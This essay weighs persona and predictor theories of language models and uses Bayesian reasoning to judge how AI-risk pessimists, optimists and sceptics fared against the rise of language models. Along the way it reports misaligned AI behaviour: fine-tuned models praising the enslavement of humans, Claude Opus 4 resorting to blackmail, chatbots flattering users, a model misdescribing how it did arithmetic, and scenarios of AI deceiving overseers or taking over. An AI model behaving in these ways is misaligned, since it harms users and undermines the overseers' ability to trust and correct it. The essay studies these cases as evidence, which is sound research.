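Both families of theory about language models start from pretraining and draw different lessons from it.

The persona account holds that a network learns to produce many human-like characters because human text is full of them, and that tuning then selects one. janus's *Simulators* (2022) gave an influential version, which treats the network as a kind of physics and the characters as things that happen within it. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) applies the idea to assistants, holding that tuning teaches the network what sort of character the assistant is and that much of the assistant's behavior follows from that character. Each training example is evidence of what kind of person the assistant would have to be to give that answer.

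In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Some web pages list a scrambled code followed by the text that produced it. A person can easily write such a page by starting from the text, but a perfect predictor sees the code first and would have to break it. Similarly, the author of a scientific paper only has to report the results, but a predictor has to work them out. Predicting people is therefore a different task from being a person, and in the limit a harder one. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if networks trained on this task ended up thinking like people.

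The two accounts are partly compatible. A network could work in a thoroughly inhuman way and still produce human-like characters, much as an actor can play someone unlike herself. The accounts differ on how well the character predicts what the system will do, especially in situations unlike anything in its training.

Each theory fit evidence that was already known when it appeared. GPT-3 could continue a text in almost any voice, which fits the persona account. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat people at guessing the next word, which fits Yudkowsky's account. Neither fact should count for much now, because both theories were written with facts like these in mind.

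Both accounts can also explain opposite behaviours. Human writing includes saints, liars and murderous robots, so a defender of personas can find a character to match almost any behaviour. The defender can say that tuning selected a kind character if the assistant is kind, and that it failed to exclude a villain if the assistant threatens a user. A defender of the predictor account can say that a humane assistant shows how well the network predicts humane people, and that a bizarre one shows how alien the network's underlying machinery is. To gain support, each account must make a risky prediction, meaning one that would probably fail if the account were false.

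The persona account led to a prediction in 2023. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi and colleagues proposed that networks group truthful writers together because their texts share features. If so, tuning a network on true answers about some topics should make it more truthful about unrelated ones, and in their experiments it did. There would have been no reason to expect this if tuning had taught the network only those particular facts.

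Yudkowsky's essay is harder to test because it is mostly about what prediction requires in the limit, but later work gives some support to its claim about how networks think. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. This fits the essay, but it was not a very risky test, since few defenders of personas had claimed that a network does arithmetic the way people do.

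### Insecure code and bad character

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test, although its experiment was not designed to test either account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, AI or power. When the researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a bored user.

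On eight questions the researchers selected, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The behaviour was therefore less common than the selected questions suggest, but it wasn't confined to them. The effect was weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5 percent of the time.

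Two comparison groups of models gave almost no misaligned answers. One was tuned on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. The result therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it, and not on the flaws alone. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there is no such reason to distrust a teacher who writes a flawed example on request.

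Later experiments found the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that the internal feature that most strongly controlled the effect also responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment in a tuned one. Further tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

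The persona account explains all this very naturally, and *The Persona Selection Model* cites emergent misalignment as evidence. But the paper appeared a year after the experiment, so it accommodated a known result rather than predicting it. The expectations of people who held each view before the experiment matter more.

The persona family had come closest to anticipating Betley and colleagues' result. In *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to be good may make an evil counterpart easier to bring out, because stories often pair heroes with their opposites. Joshi and colleagues had shown that narrow tuning can shift a broad trait. Neither predicted that training on insecure code would produce a model that praised enslaving humanity. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts, who mostly failed to predict the result. *Simulators* was more than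 two years old by then and well known among people in AI safety, so if the persona account had clearly implied the result, more of the experts should have predicted it.

Yudkowsky didn't discuss the effects of narrow tuning in his essay. When the paper came out, he wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought it suggested that good traits, including writing secure code, were becoming linked inside the network. If so, training a model to have one of them may also give it others.

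How far this should shift the odds depends on how probable each account made the result, and nobody wrote those probabilities down beforehand. To illustrate, suppose a fair reader in 2024 would have given the result a probability of 0.3 on the persona account and 0.1 on the predictor account. Even odds would then become 3 to 1 in favour of the persona account. Someone who thinks, with hindsight, that the persona account gave the result a probability of 0.9 would get 9 to 1. The survey is a good reason to prefer something like the lower figure. The work at OpenAI is separate evidence for the persona account, because the researchers could have looked inside the networks and found nothing resembling a character.

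A rival explanation, which doesn't need characters, is that tuning simply finds the smallest change to the network that fits the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to give bad advice on one topic only, but they had to penalise changes in behaviour on other topics. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the models drifted back to being bad in general. General badness also fitted the training data equally well with a smaller change to the network. A defender of personas can answer that the change is smaller because pretraining has already built characters who are bad in general. That may well be true, but the size of the change alone doesn't establish it, and on Eva and Hartmann's view the persona account gains less support while another explanation is available.

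The persona account also has trouble explaining the rates. A model that has become a villain should presumably act like one most of the time, yet GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about four times out of five. Defenders can say that tuning leaves the network with a mixture of characters and that a different one may appear each time. This is plausible, since a text predictor has to allow for several possible authors. But the proportions of the mixture can be adjusted to fit any rate from 0 to 100 percent, so the account should have a lower prior unless someone can predict those proportions in advance.

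## Does missing the language-model path count against a worldview?

Failing to foresee the language-model path to advanced AI counts against a worldview only if rival worldviews gave that path a higher probability. Critics often say that people who expect advanced AI to end badly deserve less trust because they didn't foresee language models. Judging that claim requires both the pessimists' and the optimists' probabilities, and hardly anyone on either side wrote one down.

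### Dividing up an unnamed remainder

Suppose that in 2018 a pessimistic worldview left a probability of 0.02 for all the paths its holders couldn't name, and an optimistic worldview left 0.05. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all the others in this section unless they come from a named work.) The path that came first, through language models, was one that neither side had named. If we treat 0.02 and 0.05 as the probabilities the two worldviews gave that path, even odds become 2.5 to 1 in favour of the optimist.

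But each remainder covered many unnamed paths, and only one of them came first. The probability a worldview gave to that path is the size of its remainder multiplied by the path's share of it:

P(L | worldview) = P(unnamed path | worldview) × P(L | unnamed path, worldview)

The odds of 2.5 to 1 are correct only if the language-model path had the same share of both remainders. The table shows the odds for other shares.

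| Share of the pessimist's 0.02 | Share of the optimist's 0.05 | Likelihoods | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 and 0.005 | 2.5 to 1 for the optimist |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 and 0.005 | 1.25 to 1 for the optimist |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 and 0.010 | 5 to 1 for the optimist |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.010 and 0.005 | 2 to 1 for the pessimist |

Anyone who could have stated these shares in 2018 would already have thought of the path and put it on the list. So people have to assign the shares afterwards, when they know what happened and usually want one worldview to win. A pessimist may recall that Hutter, who sponsored a prize for text compression, also worked on AI safety, and conclude that the pessimistic view could easily have included the path. An optimist may recall that Drexler pictured general AI that didn't depend on a single agent. Both memories are accurate, but neither is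 enough to determine a share. Even an honest person can go wrong here, because doubling one share or halving the other would change the result a great deal, and nothing in the record rules out either.

One safeguard is to use equal shares unless someone can cite a reason written before 2020 for making them unequal. That removes some of the temptation, but the remainders of 0.02 and 0.05 are also reconstructions. A large remainder also isn't much of an achievement, since someone who named no paths at all would have done better on this test than both of them but been no use to anyone planning for AI.

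### Which belief should take the blame?

A core claim about AI rarely predicts anything by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics in 1906. An experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false. Working out which one to give up is called the Duhem problem.

A worldview's core claim might be that it is very hard to make a capable AI do what its makers intend. That claim implies nothing about chatbots without an auxiliary assumption, such as that the difficulty will already be obvious in the first machines that understand ordinary language. Together, the two claims imply that such machines will be poor assistants, but the assistants that arrived mostly do what people ask.

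Suppose a person gave the core a credence of 0.7 and the auxiliary 0.5, and regarded them as independent. The evidence was impossible if both were true, and had a probability of 0.1 otherwise. Then

P(core | E) = (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1) / ((1 − 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54

P(auxiliary | E) = (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1) / ((1 − 0.7 × 0.5) × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23

The core falls from 0.7 to 0.54 and the auxiliary from 0.5 to 0.23. The 0.1 cancels because the evidence here matters only by ruling out the combination, the kind of case Strevens isolates in his treatment of the problem. The core survives fairly well, but that depends on how firmly the person held the auxiliary. If they had given it 0.9, the core would have fallen to 0.19. So people who were once nearly certain of an assumption, and now remember it as a detail, will lower their confidence in the core claim too little.

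Evidence usually does more than rule out a combination, because it is also more or less likely under the rivals to the core. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, works through a case from astronomy. Observations showed the Moon slowly speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists took it as a triumph. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant the observations contradicted the theory, but scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

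Dorling argues that this was rational, even though it looks like dogmatism. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and estimates that only about 2 percent of the probability belonging to rival theories was on ones that could explain the Moon's motion with the auxiliary left in place. On these figures, Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.003. The theory does not need the higher prior to hold up this well. When Dorling reverses the priors, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56, and the auxiliary to about 0.07. Newton's theory loses so little because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to explain the Moon's motion with the auxiliary in place.

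Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Marx's defenders could also blame an auxiliary hypothesis, but rival theories had expected living standards to rise, so the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx's theory.

Whether the pessimists' position is more like Newton's or Marx's depends on what their rivals expected. The next table uses the same priors of 0.7 and 0.5, and the same probability of 0.1 for helpful assistants if the core is true and the auxiliary false. It varies the probability of helpful assistants if the core is false.

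| Probability of helpful assistants if the core is false | Core afterwards | Auxiliary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

In the top row, the core becomes more probable even though the prediction drawn from it failed, because the result was even less likely under the alternatives. Dorling also describes such cases, including a theory that correctly predicts an unlikely revolution but gets the date wrong. I doubt that the top row fits AI, since people who thought alignment was manageable presumably expected useful assistants to some degree.

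 The bottom two rows are more realistic, and the choice between them again depends on forecasts that nobody recorded.

The philosopher Larry Laudan thinks this approach protects a theory too easily. In *How about Bust?*, Laudan (1997) describes Bayesians as blaming the auxiliary, lowering a few probabilities and leaving the anomaly unexplained. He contrasts this with what astronomers did in the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newtonian mechanics predicted. The auxiliary was the assumption that no large mass lay nearby. Adams and Le Verrier replaced it with the hypothesis of an unseen planet and calculated where that planet would have to be. In 1846 Galle looked for it and found Neptune. Laudan thinks deflecting blame from a prized theory is reasonable only after someone has found a replacement auxiliary that explains the anomaly and can be tested independently.

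Laudan is a little unfair to Dorling. He presents the Bayesian rule as keeping whichever hypothesis was more probable, but Dorling's reversed priors were meant to refute that rule. A Bayesian can also explain why the search for Neptune was worthwhile, as Laudan concedes in a footnote. But Laudan's demand is a good one for AI. A pessimist may replace the failed auxiliary with another, that assistants behave well because training has taught them to act the part. This explains the anomaly, but to be as useful as the Neptune hypothesis, it must also imply something people can check, such as what an assistant will do when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun than Mercury, to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit, and nobody ever found it.

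Without a requirement of this kind, a determined person can protect any core claim. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a scientific programme as a hard core of claims surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses, on which scientists blame anomalies. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, notes that Lakatos conceded that any hard core can be defended this way, even by his own standard of progress.

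### Was the agent an assumption or a premise?

The language-model path most obviously counts against the claim that AI will arrive as a goal-directed agent. Pessimists can give up this claim and keep their conclusion if it was only an auxiliary assumption, but if it was a premise of their argument, they have to give up the conclusion too.

A simple way to tell whether a claim is a premise of an argument is to remove it and see whether the argument still works. The classic argument is that a powerful agent with the wrong goal will protect that goal, gather resources and get its way against weaker agents. Without the agent, nothing would protect the goal or gather resources, so goal-directedness is plainly a premise.

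But "AI will arrive as an agent" combines the claim that the first general systems will be agents with the claim that the dangerous ones will be. The argument depends on the second claim but not the first, which is the one language models contradicted. Bostrom could describe oracles and tools in 2014 without giving up his conclusion because he thought they might come first and still not remain the only kind of system.

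The claim about what comes first also differs from the auxiliary in the Duhem example, because language models contradict it directly, not just in combination with the core. If the claim were independent of the core, its probability would fall to zero and the core's wouldn't change. For most people the two can't have been fully independent, because the kind of AI that comes first is some evidence about the kind that comes later.

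Suppose a pessimist was 90 percent confident that dangerously powerful AI would be goal-directed, and put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 if it was and 0.05 if it wasn't, which gives 0.455 overall. Suppose also that the language-model path was half as probable if they were right about goal-directedness as if they were wrong. Their odds of 9 to 1 then fall to 4.5 to 1, so their confidence drops to 82 percent and their probability of catastrophe to about 0.42. Another pessimist might have started at the same 0.455 but expected dangerous agents only because they thought the first general AI would be one. After language models arrive, this person's probability of catastrophe should be close to 0.05.

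Both kinds of pessimist probably existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now argue their case about AIs trained by methods like today's, which suggests that the order of arrival was an auxiliary assumption for them. Readers who had found it hard to conceive of a general AI that didn't maximize utility must have treated that order as closer to a premise, so they had more to reconsider. We can't tell from the structure of a published argument how much of any one reader's confidence rested on each part.

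### Predicting the destination without the journey

Rob Bensinger has defended MIRI by saying that it mostly made no predictions about the exact path to superintelligence, because the outcome is easier to predict than how it will come about. He compares this with spaceflight, where someone could have used physics to argue that people would one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. He adds that MIRI expected to be surprised by something, since it would be odd if a vague picture of the future, held with low confidence, matched what happened.

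Others have offered other analogies. Climate scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 even though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. An atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but after an hour it will almost certainly have decayed. A person playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

The principle is sound, but it applies only when the destination is about equally probable on every path, including the paths nobody has imagined. The probability of a destination D, such as catastrophe, is the average of its probabilities on the possible paths, weighted by how probable each path is. If there are a hundred equally probable paths and D has a probability of 0.9 on each, then D has a probability of 0.9 overall, even though no path has a probability above 1 percent. Someone who guessed the wrong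 path would still have the right probability for D. If D instead has a probability of 0.9 on half of the paths and 0.1 on the other half, its probability depends heavily on which half contains the real path.

In each analogy, we have good reason to think that the paths converge. Physicists had tested the laws of motion and gravity on cannonballs and planets long before anyone built a Moon rocket, and the law of decay has been confirmed on countless atoms. The chess analogy assumes a single opponent that wants to win and whose win is our loss, and people dispute each of these assumptions about AI. Pessimists argue that the paths to powerful AI also converge, because nearly any of them will eventually produce systems that pursue goals, and nearly any goal makes control of resources useful. This is the right kind of argument, but it has been tested much less than the law of gravity.

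The climate analogy also helps the critics. A scientist who predicts the climate of 2100 will usually have predictions for 2040 and 2070 as well, and we would be suspicious of one who didn't. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month, though not what colour it is. So a theory that predicts an outcome need not predict everything that happens on the way, but it should normally predict the things that depend on the same mechanism. The radioactive atom is an exception, because its past behaviour gives no sign of when it will decay. The existence of both kinds of case doesn't settle whether AI is more like the asteroid or the atom.

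MIRI did make some predictions about the path AI would take, and the defence that it made none can't cover those. Bensinger acknowledges that before deep learning took off, MIRI thought that adding computing power without deep new insights into intelligence was less likely to be the key, and that events proved this wrong. He also grants that in 2017 the GPT models would have surprised MIRI more than many other paths.

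### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025 three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize broadened these complaints into a general criticism. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences alien to ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The three co-founders have an interest in the dispute, since they begin by saying that critics claim their work endangers the world.

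The essay asks for a theory with some evidence behind it, not an actual unfriendly superintelligence, and says that a theory of deep learning with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". It adds that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would get capable ones to behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their views were compatible with both. The essay leaves open whether they reinterpreted their old claims or had made claims vague enough to fit anything, but concludes that either way the theory explains data only after the fact.

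The charge is too strong if taken literally. If people build superintelligence by current methods and live alongside it for thirty years, the book's thesis is false, and at least some pessimists say they would count this heavily against themselves. But if the thesis is true, nobody will be alive to use the result. The complaint that matters is about predictions that could be checked beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence of this kind. Their online appendix lists cases in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Grok produced antisemitic abuse and ChatGPT flattered its users after an update. They say this behaviour looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human. This is a good reply to the claim about alien drives, because a theory of human-like drives makes blackmail and flattery at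 least as probable. But Yudkowsky and Soares were also arguing against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, and the same cases count against that view. One reader of the essay made the related point that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous enough.

The pessimists' use of this evidence commits them to something in return. A person's present credence has to equal the average of the credences they might end up with:

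P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Anyone who counts bad behaviour such as blackmail as evidence for H must accept that its absence would have been evidence against H. The two effects need not be the same size. Suppose the probability of at least one such incident by 2025 is 0.9 under H and 0.6 under its rival. An incident then favours H by 1.5 to 1, while no incident would have favoured the rival by 4 to 1.

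Yudkowsky and Soares's more careful position is that language models' good behaviour is noisy evidence. Developers trained the assistants repeatedly until they said friendly things, so their friendliness tells us little about what is going on inside. Friendly talk is almost certain whether the underlying motives are kind or alien, which puts the likelihood ratio near 1. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make us suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. But the cookies are weak evidence, and we trust the coworker mainly because we know that very few people poison their colleagues. For AI there is no agreed base rate, so each side supplies its own. Barnett and colleagues reason from the history of technologies that people made safer by trial and error, while Yudkowsky and Soares reason from the range of possible goals,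 most of which, they think, turn out badly when a powerful system pursues them.

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point about the range of situations in which people use AIs. Friendly talk may be weak evidence, but by their account millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, often with new tools and powers, and as of late 2025 had rarely if ever caught one plotting against humanity. A pessimist can reply that a system too weak to win would not try. That reply is legitimate if the pessimist said so beforehand, but it means that catching a weak system plotting could not have counted as evidence for their view.

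Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguments that aren't empirical. One wrote that many of the relevant behaviours won't appear until systems are very capable, and that a person who can work out a deceptive strategy beyond today's models already has reason to worry about future ones. They are right that the logic can be checked without experiments on chatbots, and that the conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises taken together, but the premises still need support. For Yudkowsky and Soares, much of it comes from biology, where natural selection produced creatures with tastes that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection acts only on the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network, so the results should follow the training data much more closely. Evidence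 from another field can support a view about AI, as evidence from planets supported a view about rockets, but only to the extent that the same mechanism operates in both.

### What vagueness costs

Declining to predict the path is reasonable for someone who doesn't know it. Suppose there are twenty possible paths. A cautious worldview gives each of them a probability of 0.05, while a bold one puts 0.6 on a favourite and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the other nineteen, or about 0.02 each. If the favourite comes first, the odds move 12 to 1 towards the bold worldview. If any other path comes first, they move about 2.4 to 1 towards the cautious one. Spreading probability widely protects a person from backing the wrong path, but it also means they will never win by much.

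Limiting a theory's scope becomes illegitimate when people do it selectively, excluding the language-model path because it surprised them and then including the next bad incident because it didn't.

Yudkowsky has been unusually explicit about how little his view implies for the years before the catastrophe. In a debate about how fast AI would transform the economy, he described his mainline expectation as growth that "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Ordinary growth doesn't refute his view, because he expected it, but it doesn't support his view either, because people who expect no catastrophe expected it too. If someone gives this view a credence of 30 percent, and the view puts no probability on the catastrophe coming within ten years, then after ten ordinary years their credence should still be 30 percent. If the view gave the catastrophe a 10 percent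 chance of coming in that time, their credence should now be about 28 percent. A worldview can't gain support from years in which it predicts the same things as its rivals. Anyone who has grown more confident in it should be able to name something they have seen that it made more probable than its rivals did.

If the pessimists' view offers no early test, that hurts their own aims most. They want governments and companies to act before the decisive moment, and most of the people they need to persuade don't already share their priors. Without an early test, they can persuade those people only with the argument for convergence.

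### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists did not obviously predict the path any better. An optimist who thought advanced AI would be safe because it would consist of many narrow services was also wrong about what came first. The claim that technologies become safer as people use them and fix the problems is also about the destination, and nobody could have derived GPT-3 from it. One critic of the pessimists has admitted that in 2019 he thought it might take a lot of new research to get a model to follow intentions and avoid harmful side effects as well as GPT-4 does. He was surprised when fairly simple training on human feedback was enough. A much more worried researcher says that if someone had described GPT-4's training to him in 2019, he would have predicted its behaviour correctly. The admission is more credible than the claim, as admissions usually are, but neither can replace a forecast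 recorded at the time.

Sceptics, who thought that general AI was a distant prospect, may have the most to explain. If the language-model path had a probability of 0.001 under their worldview, 0.004 under the pessimists' and 0.005 under the optimists', then three worldviews that started out equally credible would end up at 10, 40 and 50 percent respectively. Sceptics can also use Duhem's escape, by saying that fluent language turned out to need less intelligence than they had assumed. That may be true, but it replaces one auxiliary assumption with another, so they still face Laudan's question of what the machines should still be unable to do, and by when. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, remarks, without exempting any camp, that many people with very confident opinions about AI's future would have been equally confident five years earlier.

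Optimists do have a better claim to credit if we separate the arrival of language models from how manageable they turned out to be. Write M for the fact that the early assistants mostly did what people asked. Then

P(L and M | worldview) = P(L | worldview) × P(M | L, worldview)

With shares of 0.2 and 0.1, the first factor favoured the optimist by only 1.25 to 1, and a small change in the shares could have reversed it. To estimate the second factor, people have to say how well a text predictor should behave if their general view of alignment is correct. They can give reasons for their answer, and they needn't have thought of language models in 2018. If an optimist would have given M a probability of 0.6 and a pessimist 0.3, the second factor favours the optimist by 2 to 1, and the two factors multiply to 2.5 to 1. A pessimist who thinks that weak systems would behave well in any case will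 put both figures near 0.6, which leaves the optimist almost no advantage.

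## Did the language-model path make catastrophe more or less likely?

Even someone who credits neither optimists nor pessimists with foresight has to decide whether the language-model path is more or less dangerous than the alternatives they had in mind. People disagree about how dangerous that path is and about the alternatives.

"Made more likely" is also ambiguous, because an event can change the danger itself or only change what people know about it. Ord gives an example of each from climate change. People have cut their expected emissions, which made extreme warming less likely. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than they feared. The discovery that a network can learn human concepts from text is like the new climate estimate, because it revealed something that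 was already true. A race between companies to sell chatbots is more like extra emissions, because it changed the danger itself. Both should affect a person's credence in catastrophe.

### Why Ord revised his view

Ord wrote *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, when game-playing programs led the field, and he focused on the classic scenario of an agent that outmanoeuvres humanity. By early 2024 he thought this scenario no longer applied directly, because language models aren't inherently agents.

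Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models, so he didn't claim that the danger had gone. But he argued that people don't have to build such agents. A developer might make a safe general AI that isn't an agent and use it to help control agents, or governments might ban advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI. Neither would be possible if every general AI were an agent.

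These options reduce the risk only if someone uses them. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.3 if developers turn language models into agents as soon as they can, and 0.1 if they use the delay well. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those below unless they come from a named work.) If developers have a one in four chance of using the delay well, the probability of catastrophe on this path is 0.25, only slightly below 0.3. Agents are commercially valuable, and developers have since built many of them.

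Ord also thinks the new systems have a source of information about human values that the game-playing programs lacked. They were trained on roughly a trillion words, including the kind of record of human conduct that Russell had suggested machines could learn from. Nobody knew how to teach a Go program about human values. The challenge now, he says, is to make AI care about ethics rather than to give it enough information about ethics.

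Ord also sees a possible benefit in slower progress. The range of human ability is special for a system that learns from human writing, and he suggests that such a system might level off there, or improve more slowly once it needs a new kind of training. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass through that range very quickly because he saw nothing special about it. Ord's suggestion is the most tentative part of his case. Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can be harder than writing it counts against a natural ceiling at human level, and how fast a new kind of training works is an open question until somebody tries it.

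Some of the changes Ord describes are for the worse. Language models need so much computing power that a leading laboratory can no longer be a nonprofit or a rich company's side project. The laboratories now depend on corporate partners who want quick products and more control over the research. In 2023 the race between laboratories became a race between the largest companies on Earth. Ord also warns that language models will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities. Someone could accept all his hopeful claims about values and still conclude that the language-model path has raised the overall risk.

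### Barnett's argument, premise by premise

If giving AI information about human values used to be a serious difficulty, the language-model path has removed one. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI's writers had indeed regarded it as serious, and that they should now be more optimistic. His argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* has roughly six steps:

1. One way to make a powerful AI safe is to write down a function that ranks outcomes about as people would, and then to build a system that cares about maximizing it.
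2. MIRI's writers thought that both tasks were hard. The main reason they gave for the difficulty of specifying the function was that human values are complex.
3. They were asking for a function that matched ordinary human judgement, not perfect moral wisdom.
4. GPT-4 comes close to this standard in text. It usually tells good outcomes from bad ones, and it usually does what a user means.
5. People can obtain these judgements by asking for them, so they could use a successor's judgements as the function.
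6. Specifying human values is therefore easier than MIRI's writers thought, and they should consider alignment as a whole somewhat easier.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, because an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, and then nobody could use its understanding. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He also doesn't claim that MIRI's writers expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, though many readers thought he did.

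*Alignment is proven tractable* gives an example of the behaviour in the fourth step. A child asks a language model how to find the farm where their dog went to live. The model infers that the dog has probably died and tells the child to ask their parents, whereas a system that took the question literally would have looked for farms.

The last step depends on how a person had divided the difficulty:

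P(success) = P(people can specify the values) × P(the AI cares about them | people can specify them)

Suppose someone had put these at 0.5 and 0.1, for a 5 percent chance of success. If they raise the 0.5 to 0.9 because of GPT-4, their estimate rises to 9 percent. For someone who started with 0.95 for the first factor, raising it to 0.99 would only move the estimate from 9.5 to 9.9 percent. Neither person can get above 10 percent without raising the second factor, the probability that the AI will care.

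### What did the older texts mean?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answer that understanding values was never the hard part. Yudkowsky says that since 1996 he has not expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks it is straightforward in principle to get something into an AI's predictions, but not into its preferences. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to put into the preferences. He compares GPT-4's grasp of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but the lack of them was not what prevented people from building one.

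People argue most about Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until events score well on a function the user has entered. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out. Barnett takes the lesson to be that it is very hard to put into a wish all the judgements a person would make. For Yudkowsky, the lesson is that those judgements are complicated, regardless of who or what has to learn them.

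The story can't settle the matter because the Pump has neither understanding nor motives. It pursues whatever function the user enters, so specifying a wish also makes the machine pursue it. A reader could therefore naturally conclude that specification was the problem, but the story doesn't show how easily a machine could learn the specification from examples.

The story does raise a difficulty for Barnett's fifth step. The Pump has a Regret Button and treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. But a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, so this terrible outcome scores very well. Any function that agrees with people about ordinary cases may have a few errors of this kind, and a strong enough search will find them. GPT-4's good answers to everyday questions are only weak evidence that its successors' judgements would remain accurate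 under such a search.

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda supports its writers' account more directly. It warns that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be deliberately built to pursue them. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. But the agenda also defines the value learning problem as designing an agent that both learns people's preferences and acts on them.

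In his talk the same year, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the system properly to the result. This is good evidence for Barnett's second step, since people rarely call a trivial task critical. It doesn't show which of the two tasks Soares thought was harder, or by how much, or whether he would have accepted a chatbot's answers as a solution to either. An explanation on the website Arbital set a much higher standard, requiring a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's value.

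Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers considered specification hard, but they also seem to have always considered motivation a further problem. The calculation depends on how much of their pessimism came from each, which can't be determined from the texts. A year later Barnett regretted having replied to MIRI's framing and restated his main point. He says that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 expected a general AI to follow its stated goal rigidly and literally, and that today's language models generally don't behave that way. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what any one writer privately believed.

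### Does knowing values help with caring about them?

Barnett's opponents could accept the history and still question how GPT-4's knowledge is useful. One participant suggested that it makes human values easier to describe, because the values are complicated but "ask GPT what is good" is a very short instruction. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his view. Bensinger replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also a short instruction, and that being able to phone strangers has not solved any part of alignment.

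Defenders of Barnett answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine that decides. That difference makes the advice better, but it doesn't give the machine a motive to follow it.

Bensinger also gives a reason to expect training to make an AI's beliefs accurate without making its preferences good. He says that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about biology will probably reason badly about economics too, so training on almost any hard task pushes it towards accurate beliefs. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare may be just as good at both subjects as one that does.

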